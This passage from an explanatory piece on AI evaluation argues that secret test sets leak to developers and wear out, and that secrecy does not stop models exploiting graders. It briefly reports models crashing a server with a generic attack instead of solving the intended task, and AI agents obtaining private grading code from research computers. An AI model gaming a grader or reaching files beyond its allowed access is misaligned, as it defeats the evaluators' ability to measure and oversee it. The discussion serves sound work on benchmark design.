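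All of these arrangements assume that the owner can keep the rest of the test secret. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally sends the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to store them. A contract can forbid the developer to train on them, but the evaluator will find it hard to check whether the developer has complied. *IBIB* discloses that its runs used up a private reserve of questions. Any hidden set that evaluators use often enough will need replacing for the same reason.

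Hiding the questions also doesn't stop a model from exploiting the grader. NIST gives examples of models that crashed a server with a generic attack instead of using the weakness the test was about. According to OpenAI, AI agents obtained private grading code from the company's own research computers in July 2026. So a team that relies on secrecy also has to pay for security. A university group that publishes its requests avoids that expense and can spend the money on writing new ones.
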